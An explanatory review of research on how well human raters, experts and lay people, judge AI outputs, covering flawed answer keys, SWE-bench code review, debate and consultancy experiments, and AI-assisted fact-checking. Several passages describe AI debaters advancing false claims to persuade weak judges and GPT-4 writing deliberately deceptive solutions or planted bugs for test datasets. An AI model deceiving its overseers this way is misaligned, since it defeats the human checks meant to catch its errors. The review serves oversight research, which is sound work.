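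Hints about the answer key can have a similar effect. Partway through the medical questions, Recchia and colleagues began telling the clinicians that, according to the key, the AI whose answers they were reviewing was right only 20% of the time. The one clinician who reviewed all the questions matched the key on 45.6% of questions before this warning and 57.6% after it, while the other clinicians' agreement with the key hardly changed. The warning may have made that one clinician more careful, but it may also have prompted them to reject the AI's answers more often. In that case, some of the extra agreement is not independent evidence that the key is correct.

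### An expert-written exam with wrong answers

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 difficult questions that AI developers widely use to compare models. Experts wrote the questions for the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, a data company. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) report in *Humanity's Last Exam* that only questions leading models had failed were kept, and that each then received one to three reviews.

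This filter favours questions with wrong answer keys, because a model that answers such a question correctly appears to fail it. If 50 of 1,000 submitted questions have a wrong key, and a model can solve 80% of the other 950, it fails 190 sound questions and nearly all of the 50 bad ones. The share of questions with wrong keys then rises from 5% of those submitted to about 21% of those kept. The medical questions in *FindTheFlaws* went through a similar filter, which may partly explain why the clinicians disagreed with the key so often.

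FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, noticed errors while testing its agents on the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. It then had human reviewers and AI check those questions against published research. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that about 29% had incorrect or misleading answers. The exam's original reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to verify the answer fully.

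Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam Results* had already announced that the exam's makers were offering a reward for finding major errors. After the audit, they ran their own check and revised their paper. They found an error rate of 18%, according to a September 2025 update to the forum post *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers*. FutureHouse also released a smaller set of vetted questions.

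*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a more thorough revision from Alibaba, whose own models compete on the exam. It kept 668 questions unchanged, corrected 1,143 and left 689 unresolved. Some corrections changed only the explanation printed with an answer, so not all 1,143 questions had a wrong reference answer. Among the questions that failed the first check, 38% of those in biology and medicine had an invalid answer, while about two-thirds of those in chemistry had a valid one.

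The corrections raised the scores of all seven models with published results. On text questions whose wording or answer had changed, the models' accuracy rose from 8–20% to 43–52%. On the full set of text questions, it rose by roughly 8 to 12 percentage points, and the models' ranking stayed the same.

All seven also scored higher on the corrected questions than on the exam as a whole. The original filter could explain this, since it would have kept an easy question if the key was wrong. But Zhai and colleagues also used several models to find suspect answers and suggest repairs. Human experts made the final decisions, but they may have leaned towards the models' answers. Some of the improvement would then come from errors that the models and the corrected key share. Experts who had not seen any model's answer could test this by checking a sample of the corrected questions.

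### Code that passes the tests and fails review

In software, two reasonable references can disagree because they measure different things, so a disagreement with the reference doesn't always mean that somebody was wrong, unlike in the cases discussed so far.

In SWE-bench Verified, AI systems try to fix 500 reported problems in open-source projects, and automated tests check whether each fix works. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) compares the tests with the judgement of maintainers, who decide which changes a project accepts. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had four maintainers from three of the projects review 296 AI-written changes without telling them which came from an AI. About half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been accepted, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions.

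To make that adjustment, METR also had the maintainers review 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68%, and METR divided the acceptance rates for AI changes by this figure. After the adjustment, the maintainers' pass rates were on average 24 percentage points below those of the tests, compared with 35 points before it.

Dividing by 68% assumes that maintainers sometimes reject good changes but never accept bad ones. If they accept 34% of a model's changes, METR's method puts the share of good changes at 50%. But if they also accept one bad change in ten, the true share is about 41%, so the adjustment may somewhat overstate how many of the models' changes are good.

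What the gap means depends on why the maintainers rejected the changes. They rejected some because the code did not fix the reported problem or broke something else, and in those cases the tests were probably too lenient. They rejected others because the code was verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Such code may still work, so the passing test result and the rejection can both be correct.

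Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that developers write tests to check one particular change, so a different but valid solution may fail them. METR found this on only one of the 27 problems it checked, though it did not choose the problems at random.

The choice of reference can greatly change a headline result. METR also estimated the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a person. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was about 50 minutes when scored by the tests and 8 minutes when scored by the maintainers. The exact figures are unstable, but METR considers the large gap robust. It does not conclude that the models are incapable of writing acceptable code, since they had one attempt and no feedback, and newer models may do better. The maintainers also had to work without their usual automated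 checks.

### Marking the error as well as the verdict

A rater can also reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. Suppose a proof goes wrong at step seven, and a rater rejects it because they wrongly believe step three is a mistake. The verdict still counts as correct, but the same reasoning would lead the rater to reject a sound proof.

Recchia and colleagues built *FindTheFlaws* to let researchers detect this. It contains five datasets in which experts checked the solutions and described or located the errors.

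| Dataset | Subject | Where the errors come from | Size |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Modified TheoremQA | Mostly mathematics and science | GPT-4 corrupted written solutions | 95 questions |
| Adversarial MedQA | Medicine | GPT-4 made them while answering | 319 questions, 222 of them reliable |
| CELS | Law, surgery and the Lojban language | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 argued for both answers to each question | 452 arguments |
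| GPQA Diamond Plus | Graduate-level science | GPT-4 drafted deceptive solutions, and experts made most of them subtler | 191 questions |
| Python650 | Programming | GPT-4 planted bugs, which tests confirmed | 648 programs |

The programming dataset shows how often a correct verdict comes with poor reasoning. Each program has an AI-written argument that it works and another that it doesn't. Annotators found problems in the argument for the correct verdict in 323 of 648 cases.

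This information is particularly useful for studying debate. If judges become less accurate on harder questions, they may be struggling to follow the arguments. More worryingly, both AIs, including the one defending the correct answer, may have started to use false claims because those persuade the judge. Accuracy alone can't distinguish these explanations, but with *FindTheFlaws*, a researcher can check whether an AI's objections point to the errors that experts marked.

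Researchers can also choose a model that does badly on one of the datasets as the weaker judge and have a more capable model argue the case. But the errors came from models released in 2023 and early 2024, so success at catching them may not carry over to current systems' mistakes.

### When no fact settles the matter

One of the two Lojban experts objected to 18 of the 48 Lojban questions because both sentences offered as answers broke a rule of sentence construction. The other expert replied that Lojban speakers disagree about whether breaking this rule makes a sentence ungrammatical. Given that disagreement, more time would not have helped the experts.

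Researchers can compute an "accuracy" for judgements of helpfulness and tone, but it often measures only agreement with a chosen group, or with a written standard as particular people apply it. Goldfarb and colleagues accept that experts sometimes disagree deeply, and they call this "reasonable pluralism". In such cases Forum AI consults a larger group and, if that group is also divided, takes a majority vote. This gives the company a label to train its automated judge on.

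Scoring raters against a majority preference can be misleading. If 60% of people prefer the shorter of two replies, a randomly chosen person who honestly reports their own preference will match the reference answer 60% of the time. Someone who prefers long replies could score 100% by guessing what most people want. Researchers should decide whether they want raters to report their own preference or to predict other people's. If they want predictions, they can ask raters to estimate the percentage who prefer the shorter reply, and it is better to score those estimates against the actual 60%.

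## What subject knowledge changes

When a question has a correct answer, hiring raters who know the subject usually improves the ratings. It is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from their knowledge, because experts in these studies often also spend longer on each item, earn more and go through stricter selection than lay raters.

### Knowledge, rating skill and familiarity with AI

A lawyer who checks an AI's answer to a legal question draws on knowledge of the law. Rating skill is separate from this knowledge and includes checking a quotation against its source, applying a scale the same way all day, and noticing when one is guessing. Familiarity with AI systems also helps, such as knowing that a model may invent a citation.

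In the experiment by Bowman and colleagues, the people who worked with an AI assistant mostly became familiar with how it behaved, which required no knowledge of law or chemistry. They came to trust its statements of fact but not its arithmetic, and they noticed that it sometimes went along with their misunderstandings. Several learned to ask about each possible answer separately and to reset the conversation in between, so that earlier replies would not influence later ones.

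Familiarity with AI goes out of date, however. In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) asked people whether a person or a machine had written a text. One participant said that AI usually has terrible grammar. By then GPT-3, which produced many of the texts, wrote fluently, so bad grammar was a poor clue.

### What degrees, approval rates and tests show

Researchers can rarely find out in advance whether a rater knows the answers to a study's questions, so they rely on indirect signs such as degrees. A degree shows that someone passed exams in a broad subject, but it is weaker evidence that they can answer a particular question. The clinicians in *FindTheFlaws*, for example, matched the medical answer key little more than half the time.

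On Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, researchers often select workers by approval rate, the share of past tasks that clients accepted. Clark and colleagues required a rate above 95% and more than 1,000 completed tasks. They still rejected 18.6% of participants, for instance because their explanations were vague or copied from the task. Workers can have a high approval rate without doing good work, because clients who don't check the work have no reason to reject it.

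Screening tests are more informative when they resemble the job. In *Beyond Prompts* (Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues, 2026), one group of raters had to pass a standard English test. Candidates for a more expert group had to correct a translation, studying the context and checking facts in the source, and then attend an interview. The second procedure is a much better test of whether someone can find translation errors. It also selects for patience and care, so a difference between the groups may not come from knowledge of translation.

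Sandwiching experiments have the opposite difficulty, because they need raters who don't know the answers. Bowman and colleagues hired ten people through Surge AI, a data-labelling company, and two of them did far too well to serve as non-experts. One answered 84% of exam questions correctly without help, while the other four people on that task averaged 57%. The other got 89% on stories that the rest of the group had too little time to read, compared with an average of 49%. Bowman and colleagues could not rule out cheating entirely but thought the two were unusually talented at trivia and speed-reading. They discovered this only because they had tested everyone without the AI, which is the most direct way to find out what raters know.

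### Experts and skilled outsiders on the same questions

*GPQA* (2023), by Rein and colleagues, is the best-known measurement of the gap between experts and other capable people. Specialists wrote difficult four-option multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Other people who held or were studying for a PhD in the same field then tried to answer them. Skilled non-experts with comparable training in a different field also tried, so a physicist might attempt a chemistry question.

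The experts answered 65% correctly. The non-experts answered 34%, although they spent more than 30 minutes per question on average and could use anything on the web except AI assistants. Guessing alone would give 25%. If people either know an answer or guess at random, the share they know is

(accuracy − 0.25) / 0.75

which comes to about 53% for the experts and 12% for the non-experts.

This comparison isolates subject knowledge better than most. Both groups had advanced scientific training and were presumably used to reading difficult material, so the main difference was their field. It also shows how little searching helps when a person doesn't know which facts matter or how to combine them. Part of the gap is by design, though, because the researchers set out to write questions that outsiders could not answer with a search engine.

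The experts' score is surprisingly low. After seeing the question writers' explanations, they acknowledged clear mistakes in some of their answers, and without these their accuracy would have been 74%. Some of the mistakes were probably slips, but experts may also have deferred to a writer whose explanation sounded confident, so the 74% figure is not entirely independent of the answer key.

GPQA measured how well people answer questions, which is a slightly different skill from judging answers. A chemist from a neighbouring field who cannot solve a problem might still notice that a solution breaks a conservation law. The 34% therefore shows what skilled outsiders can do alone, and an oversight method would have to improve on it. The strongest AI models have since overtaken the experts on GPQA, so they no longer fall between the outsiders and the experts.

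### When experts change the ranking

Researchers who study generated text had faced the same problem earlier with easier material. They often hired crowd workers, who were cheap and could read the language, but it was unclear whether being able to read the language was enough to judge the text well.

Clark and colleagues gave 780 crowd workers five passages each, drawn from stories, news articles and recipes. People had written about half of the passages, and a model had written the rest. Workers identified the source correctly 57.9% of the time when the model was GPT-2, but only 49.9% of the time, no better than chance, when it was the newer GPT-3. With either model, they said they were certain of about half of their answers. They cited form, such as spelling and style, nearly twice as often as content when explaining their answers, and different people sometimes drew opposite conclusions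 from the same feature.

Clark and colleagues tested no experts, so their result can't show that expertise would have helped. Raters might also fail to tell two sources apart because the texts are equally good.

Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021), in *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, asked English teachers and crowd workers to rate stories written by people and by a model. The teachers' ratings separated the human stories from the model's, but the crowd workers' ratings did not, even after strict screening. The crowd workers did better when they saw a human story beside the model's. Some of the teachers' advantage may therefore have been a clear idea of what a good story looks like, which crowd workers can partly get from a direct comparison.

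Crowd workers can judge some qualities of a text adequately but find it very hard to judge whether it is useful or repeats itself, according to evidence cited in *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of how researchers evaluate generated text.

Weak raters do the most harm when they change which system ranks first. With enough ratings, random mistakes don't change the ranking, but a shared preference for the wrong quality can reverse it. Suppose one translation system produces elegant text but distorts the meaning of three sentences in ten, while another produces stiff text but distorts one in ten. Raters who look mainly at style will prefer the first system, and adding more of them won't change the result.

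Expertise seems to have changed the results in machine translation. In *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), Freitag and colleagues had professional translators re-examine English-to-German and Chinese-to-English output from the leading systems in a 2020 competition. The professionals ranked the systems substantially differently than crowd workers had. They also clearly preferred human translations to machine ones, which the crowd had not consistently done. However, the professionals marked individual errors with the whole document in view, whereas the competition had used overall scores, so the new ranking reflects a change of method as well as of raters.

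### Professional translators and trained assessors in 2026

In a more recent comparison, Popov and colleagues, most of whom work at the Russian technology company Yandex, had 35 professional translators and 82 assessors examine English-to-Russian translations. The assessors were native Russian speakers with good English, but they were not required to have training or experience in translation. The two groups' methods were more closely matched than in the earlier comparison, because both received the same training materials and marked errors under the same rules.

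The 600 translations came from 300 passages, each translated by two systems. Their quality scores averaged 9.3 out of 10, so the errors tended to be minor. Three professionals annotated each translation independently. The researchers used two of them as references, scored the third against each, and then scored the assessors in the same way. A mark counted as matching if it overlapped the expert's mark by at least one character.

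| Annotator | Reference errors found | Marks that match the reference | Serious errors found | Better translation identified |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Professional translator | 46.8% | 44.3% | 65.3% | 75.3% |
| Assessor who sees both translations | 39.3% | 47.1% | 55.7% | 68.0% |
| Assessor who sees one at a time | 31.8% | 46.4% | 49.8% | 65.0% |

The assessors' marks matched the reference at least as often as the professionals' did, but the assessors missed more errors, and the gap was widest for serious ones. The assessors may have been able to recognise a mistake once they noticed it, but not always noticed it. They may also have missed more because they worked faster. They spent a median of 5 minutes on a translation, compared with 14 for the professionals, and the study didn't test giving assessors more time or professionals less.

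Showing the assessors, who lacked professional experience, one translation at a time instead of two lowered the share of errors they found by 7.5 percentage points, the same as the gap between them and professionals when both groups saw two. For serious errors and for picking the better translation, the gap between the groups was larger than the effect of the layout.

The reference also favours the professionals because it consists of other professionals' marks, which reflect any conventions they share, including those about taste. Even so, one professional found fewer than half the errors that another had marked, so a single expert's verdict is a rather unreliable standard for good translations.

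Popov and colleagues estimate that annotating 10,000 translations once would cost about $48,920 with professionals and $6,500 with assessors. A researcher could therefore hire seven assessors per translation for the price of one professional. The extra six would add little if all seven missed the same errors because they lacked the knowledge to spot them.

### People and an AI answering together

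If experts are too expensive or don't exist, perhaps lay people can make up for missing knowledge by questioning the AI. Bowman and colleagues tested this with two sets of multiple-choice questions. MMLU consists largely of practice questions for school, university and professional exams, many of which require specialised knowledge. QuALITY consists of questions about stories that participants had only five minutes to read. In QuALITY they lacked reading time rather than knowledge, so only MMLU bears directly on subject expertise.

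The results cover four people per task and exclude the two exceptional participants. Everyone first answered 100 questions with help from a chat assistant, then a different 100 without it. On QuALITY, the assistant's conversation included the story. Participants could ask the assistant anything and restart it whenever they wanted. They earned at least $20 an hour, with no bonus for correct answers.

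| | MMLU | QuALITY with a time limit |
|---|---:|---:|
| Person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Four people alone, by vote | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best of 20 attempts at reasoning | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Person with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the model, by vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Published estimate for experts | 90.0% | 93.5% |

The votes gave more weight to confident answers. The expert figure for MMLU is an estimate of what a panel of specialists would score. The QuALITY figure comes from people who had no time limit.

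On both tasks, people working with the model did much better than either people or the model alone. Practice is unlikely to explain this, because participants did the unaided questions last. Participants saw the correct answer after each question, which real overseers would not, but their accuracy rose by only 0.7 percentage points on average between the first and second halves of the assisted work.

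Leaving out the two strongest participants probably made the assistant look more useful. Bowman and colleagues acknowledge this and note that it makes it harder to observe cases where the assistant doesn't help. They also warn that participants sometimes accepted false claims because the model sounded plausible and they knew too little to object. With the model's help, participants' average confidence on MMLU rose from 54% to 80%. Even when the combined vote had the highest confidence the scale allowed, it was wrong 19% of the time.

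### Checking the model or deferring to it

These gains could come from skilful questioning. But Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the transcripts and suggest that on MMLU, participants may often have simply answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest.

A rough calculation shows that this strategy could be enough. Someone who scores 57.2% alone on questions with four options knows about 43% of the answers, by the same formula as before. Suppose they answer those and accept the model's answer to the other 57%, and the model is right 57.2% of the time whether or not the person knows the answer. Then the expected score is

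0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572 = 0.76

The participants scored 75.4%. On QuALITY, the same calculation predicts 72%, somewhat below the 76.8% they achieved.

The assumptions are too rough to justify such a close match on MMLU. People sometimes rule out two answers without knowing which of the others is right, and a model probably does worse on questions that people also find hard. If the assistant gave better answers when participants asked it to reason, as the best of its 20 attempts did, the strategy's predicted scores would be 80% on MMLU and 77% on QuALITY. So the arithmetic shows that participants didn't need to catch the model's mistakes by questioning it, but not what they actually did.

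Recchia and colleagues looked for more direct evidence in the length of the conversations. On MMLU, participants sent an average of 4.52 messages when their final answer was correct and 5.60 when it wasn't. They were most accurate when they sent none. Each additional message was associated with 7% lower odds of a correct answer, so five more would correspond to a drop in the chance of a correct answer from 80% to about 74%. A repeat of the experiment with a stronger model showed the same pattern.

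This fits the idea that people answered familiar questions immediately. But hard questions also prompt longer conversations, so wrong answers could follow more messages even if the conversations helped. Suppose participants send two messages on each of 50 easy questions and get 95% right, and send eight on each of 50 hard questions and get 55% right. Without the conversations, they would have got only 40% of the hard ones right. Correct answers would then follow an average of 4.2 messages and wrong answers 7.4, even though the conversations raised accuracy on the hard questions.

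The evidence is also weaker than it looks, because the 399 conversations that the test treats as separate observations came from four people answering the same 100 questions. One difficult question could therefore contribute several long conversations that ended in wrong answers. Researchers could compare people within each question to see whether those who sent more messages did better or worse. This would control for differences in difficulty between questions, though people who didn't know the answer might still have asked more. Randomly limiting the number of messages would be a better test.

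Recchia and colleagues found no such relationship on QuALITY. They point out that participants had no time to read the story and could rarely have known the answer to a question about it, so the strategy would have been of little use. Harder questions should have led to longer conversations on QuALITY too, so this result is some evidence that difficulty isn't the whole explanation. But the five-minute limit left less room for long conversations, which may have hidden the effect.

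The effect of voting also fits the idea that participants deferred to the model more on MMLU than on QuALITY. On MMLU, voting added 8.8 percentage points when people worked alone but only 2.6 when they had the model. On QuALITY, it added 1.4 points without the model and 9.2 with it. People who defer to the same model tend to repeat its mistakes, which voting can't remove, whereas people who search a story for evidence may find different passages. This evidence is only suggestive, because each condition had just 100 questions.

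In their notes on QuALITY, some participants said they checked the assistant's answers by asking for a quotation and then searching the story for it. Others searched for an unusual word from its answer. A lay person often can't check the answer to an exam question in medicine or law this way.

If Recchia and colleagues are right about MMLU, the result is weak evidence about how well people can supervise stronger models. In the strategy they describe, a person corrects the model only on questions the person can already answer. With the figures above, the person would catch about 18 of the 43 mistakes the model makes in every 100 answers. A better model might make mistakes only on questions the person can't answer, and then the person would catch none. In a small experiment by Recchia and colleagues, with questions that few participants could answer unaided, people who consulted a model scored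 69%, while the model alone scored 75%.

### Non-programmers judging code

In *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem*, a group at New York University tried to create a wider gap in knowledge by asking people who couldn't program which of two outputs a short program would produce. The participants answered after either a debate or a consultancy, and could also use a search engine.

Five judges took part in two pilots. Each judge saw two debates and two consultancies per pilot, so every figure below comes from ten verdicts.

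| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---:|---:|
| Easier programs, argued by GPT-4 Turbo | 80% correct | 100% correct |
| Harder programs, argued by Claude 3 Opus | 80% correct | 90% correct |

The judges did remarkably well for people with no programming experience, but the researchers concluded that the experiment had failed and dropped it, because they wanted to study AIs that could exploit a judge's ignorance and these couldn't. GPT-4 Turbo kept its arguments vague. When it had to claim that the text "Hello world" contained a sentence beginning with "I", it appealed to the program's "abstract logic", and the judge saw through it. Claude 3 Opus refused to help if its instructions suggested misleading anyone, and on easy programs it sometimes switched to the correct side. Harder programs reduced the refusals, but then the AI arguing for the right answer made mistakes too.

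Judges mostly relied on signs that have little to do with code. They distrusted an AI that contradicted itself or avoided a direct question. One judge accepted an answer because the AI had given the same evidence however the question was phrased. These signs help only when the AI defending the wrong answer is the less consistent one, and the researchers saw many debaters defending the right answer contradict themselves too. In the second pilot, judges gave the right answer an average probability of 87.5% when the consultant argued against it and 66% when the consultant argued for it, but with so few verdicts, this difference could easily be due to chance.

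In the first pilot, both wrong verdicts in the debates concerned the same program. It looks like a routine for converting a number to another base, which would convert 8 to 22 in base 3, but the program as printed subtracts where a correct routine would divide, so it outputs 222. A programmer would notice this by tracing the code, but a judge who can't do that has to choose between two accounts of what the program does.

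The search engine didn't help the judges much, partly because they didn't know what to look up. Several searched for the name of a variable, which the program's author had chosen arbitrarily. A commenter on the post pointed out that the judges could have asked both AIs what to search for. The researchers could have taught them this rating skill without teaching them to program.

The pilots therefore can't show whether debate works. The main problem is that debate can hardly improve the verdicts of a judge who is almost never fooled by a single dishonest AI. Ten verdicts per condition are also too few to compare debate with consultancy.

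### From lay raters to experts

Most of these experiments use lay people checking today's models as a stand-in for experts checking more capable ones. In both situations, the person can't settle the question directly and has to rely on indirect evidence. But the two situations also differ in ways that affect how much we can conclude from the results.

A lay rater could look up the knowledge they lack, whereas an expert facing a more capable AI may find that nobody has written the answer down. GPQA suggests this difference matters less than it seems, since half an hour with the web did little to help skilled outsiders. A more important difference is that experts can check things they could not have worked out themselves. A mathematician may be able to verify each step of a proof they could never have found, or try the claim on a simple case, while a lay person can't verify even one step. In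 this respect, experiments with lay raters probably make oversight look harder than it would be for experts.

Lay judges of code succeeded largely because the AIs were poor at defending false answers. A more capable system would presumably contradict itself less and choose its false claims more carefully, so its false answers would be harder to spot. Recchia and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments on people working with AI. The pair usually beat either one alone when the person was better than the AI, but typically did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Experts overseeing a model more capable than they are would be in the second situation, as lay people often are now.

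Nobody knows how large these opposing effects are, so researchers can't use lay raters' accuracy to predict that of experts. They could learn more by giving the same task, with equal time and pay, to people with different levels of knowledge, such as first-year students, graduates and specialists. If a method helped every group by a similar amount, it would be more reasonable to expect it to help experts who know less than the model.

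Experiments with AI judges suggest that the benefit may be less consistent. In *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal tested debates about code, logic and mathematics and found that debate improved on consultancy only when the judge was above a certain level of ability. In another set of experiments, Elasky and Nakasako found that weak judges tended to accept plausible arguments when both debaters were wrong, and that reading the debate made this worse. Debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions.

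Human judges may not have a similar threshold, but if they do, a method could fail with lay raters because they know too little to follow the arguments, and still work with experts. Failure with lay raters would then be weak evidence against the method, while success would be better evidence for it, provided the AI could argue convincingly for wrong answers.

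## What practice at rating changes

Most rating studies test people in a single session, when they are new to the task. Someone who checks AI output every week may become more accurate with practice, or may get bored and stop reading carefully. Jain and colleagues' fact-checking study at Google DeepMind went back to the same pool of raters several times. Raters were more accurate in the last round, and AI help that had seemed useful earlier no longer made a clear difference.

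### The fact-checking task

Jain and colleagues took 1,918 sentences from replies that Google's chatbot Gemini had given to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. A typical sentence might say that phosphorus and nitrogen fertilise algae. Three specially trained people checked each sentence, and their majority verdict became the reference answer. The raters under study came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They completed a short tutorial, had to answer every question in a comprehension quiz correctly, and then researched the sentences online.

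The researchers also trained a version of Gemini as a fact-checker. It splits a sentence into separate claims, searches the web, selects word-for-word quotations, explains what they imply about each claim, and gives a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and took the most common verdict, which matched the reference on 87.7% of sentences.

Repeated runs also gave a measure of the AI's confidence, which was the share of runs that agreed with the most common verdict. On average, 33 of the 50 runs were in a usable format. If 20 of those 33 called a sentence accurate, the AI's confidence was about 61%.

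### Sending uncertain sentences to people

The AI was more accurate than the human raters overall, but not when it was unsure. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 0.62 or lower, it was right 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of unassisted people was right 71.3% of the time. Jain and colleagues therefore used the human vote for these sentences and the AI's verdict for the other 1,638, on which the AI was right about 92% of the time:

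(1,638 × 0.924 + 280 × 0.713) / 1,918 = 0.893

The combination was right on 89.3% of sentences, 1.6 percentage points more than the AI alone, or about 30 extra correct verdicts. Even this gain may be slightly overstated, because the researchers chose the 0.62 threshold using the same sentences on which they measured the gain.

Routing by confidence also leaves many mistakes unchecked. The AI was wrong on about 236 sentences, and people didn't review about 125 of these because the AI was fairly confident about them. Routing saves a lot of human effort, but an overseer worried mainly about confident errors would also need to check a random sample of the sentences people didn't review.

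### Ten displays

In the second wave, Jain and colleagues tested whether people did better on the uncertain sentences when they saw some of the AI's work. They divided the Prolific pool into ten separate groups. One group worked alone. Another saw the AI's search queries and results, and a third also saw the quotations the AI had selected. Six groups saw various combinations of the AI's evidence and reasoning, its verdict and its confidence. The last group saw a simple form of debate, in which one fact-check argued that the sentence was accurate and another argued that it wasn't.

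Each group had about 72 people, who rated about 36 sentences each. The table gives individual accuracy on the 280 uncertain sentences for three of the groups.

| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nothing from the AI | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

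The 45% is a calculation from the other figures in its row.

Quotations helped when the AI was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong, perhaps because a quotation can be relevant even if the AI draws the wrong conclusion from it. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict made raters over-rely on it. They accepted more of its correct verdicts but also many more of its wrong ones, despite on-screen warnings that the material could be misleading. Raters who saw the verdict and confidence without the reasoning also over-relied on the AI. When they saw only the verdict, the drop in accuracy was small enough to be due to chance.

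The debate group scored 64.9%, the lowest of the ten groups, though not significantly below the group that worked alone. The debate didn't help people when the AI was right or mislead them when it was wrong, and Jain and colleagues suspect some raters ignored it. The debate had twice as much text as the next longest display, and the researchers had not trained the AI to argue both sides.

Which display looks best depends on how often the AI is right. If the AI had been right on 90% of these sentences and people had reacted to it in the same way, they would have been about 82% accurate with the display of reasoning and a verdict, compared with 78% with the quotations. People would still have misjudged more than half of the sentences the AI got wrong. A researcher who looked only at overall accuracy could therefore choose the display that is worse for catching the AI's mistakes.

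The advantage of the quotations is also less certain than it looks. Jain and colleagues compared nine displays with the same unassisted group, and only the quotations gave a significant improvement (p = 0.023). If none of the displays had any effect, the chance that at least one of nine independent comparisons would give a p-value this low is about 19%.

### The third wave

Before the third wave, Jain and colleagues offered the quotation display to everyone who had taken part earlier. With these people's majority votes on the uncertain sentences, people and AI together were right 91.3% of the time, up from 89.3% with the unassisted votes of the first wave. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that some of the improvement may have come from practice, because the people who saw quotations had rated sentences before.

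The third wave had four groups, averaging 471 people each. One group worked alone, another saw the quotations, and the other two saw the quotations, reasoning and verdict. One of those two also saw the AI's confidence.

Unassisted raters were now right on 82.7% of all sentences, compared with 75.1% in the first wave. On the 280 uncertain sentences, they were right on 74.1%, compared with 67.3% in the second wave. The quotations no longer made a significant difference, and the fullest display, which included confidence, lowered accuracy from 74.1% to 70.0%. Routing still worked, and the AI and unassisted raters together reached 90.3%.

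If the study had stopped after the second wave, its results would have supported using the quotations and shown no harm on average from the fullest display. One reason for the change could be that deferring to the AI lowers accuracy more as people improve. The AI was right on 60.5% of the uncertain sentences in both waves. If raters copied its answers on a random 30% of those sentences, their accuracy would fall by about 2 percentage points from 67.3%, but by about 4 points from 74.1%. In practice, people probably defer more when they are unsure, which would explain why the fullest display did no overall harm in the second wave.

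The quotations' initial success may have been partly luck. Their estimated benefit on the log-odds scale fell from 0.31 (standard error 0.14) in the second wave to 0.08 (standard error 0.18) in the third. The drop of about 0.22 has a standard error of about 0.23, so chance could easily account for it. The comparison is rough, since the later estimate uses majority votes and a slightly larger set of sentences. The evidence that the fullest display became harmful is somewhat stronger.

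### Was it practice?

Jain and colleagues attribute the rise from 75.1% to 82.7% to experience. That is plausible, but they did not randomly choose who would practise, and the third wave had no separate group of newcomers for comparison.

The mix of raters may have changed. Suppose half the raters in a pool are right 85% of the time and the other half 65%, for an average of 75%. If weaker raters leave until they make up only an eighth of the pool, the average rises to 82.5% although nobody has learned anything. That would be a drastic change, but a smaller one could still explain part of the gain. It is also unclear how much practice the later raters had. If nobody belonged to two groups, nearly 1,900 people took part in the third wave and only about 720 in the ten groups of the second, so many of the later raters must have practised only in the first wave or the smaller follow-up studies,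 or not at all.

Repeated sentences probably matter less. Raters could have seen a sentence they had already checked, since the researchers used the same collection throughout. But a rater who had already rated 100 of the 1,918 sentences would expect to recognise only one or two in a random set of 28. Raters also may not have known whether their earlier verdicts were right, since Jain and colleagues describe feedback only for the comprehension quiz.

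The time spent on each sentence is a more serious alternative explanation for the improvement. Raters completed 25.2 sentences per hour in the first wave and 13.0 in the third, so the average time per sentence rose from 2.4 to 4.6 minutes. They may have improved only because they did more research on each sentence.

The 13.0 figure averages all four groups, three of which also had AI material to read, so it does not directly show how fast people worked alone. But they almost certainly slowed down too. In the study before the third wave, people who saw quotations completed 14.8 sentences per hour. If the quotation group kept up that pace and the unassisted group still completed 25.2, the other two groups would have averaged only 6 per hour, or ten minutes per sentence.

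But practice or a change in who took part is a more likely explanation for the later improvement than the slower pace. Raters in the second wave were already averaging 14.2 sentences per hour, and unassisted accuracy on the uncertain sentences still rose almost 7 percentage points by the third wave. A change in the analysis may also have contributed. To limit the influence of fast raters, Jain and colleagues counted only each person's first 42 ratings in the second wave and first 28 in the third, which gave slower people more weight.

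Researchers could isolate the effect of practice by randomly inviting half of a new pool of raters to practise, then testing both halves in the same week on unfamiliar sentences. They would also have to test the raters who stopped practising, because otherwise the practised group would again include only those who chose to stay.

### Feedback and worked examples

Practice without feedback can also reinforce a bad habit. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 254 Czech speakers to two groups. Each participant saw 17 scored pairs of short texts, one written by a person and the other by OpenAI's GPT-4o, and said which was the human one. One group learned after every pair whether they had been right, while the other received their results only at the end.

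Feedback improved people's accuracy and made their confidence a better guide to whether they were right. Without feedback, people made the most errors when they felt most confident. Many started with false ideas about AI writing, such as expecting its style to be rigid. Feedback can correct such ideas even when most raters share them.

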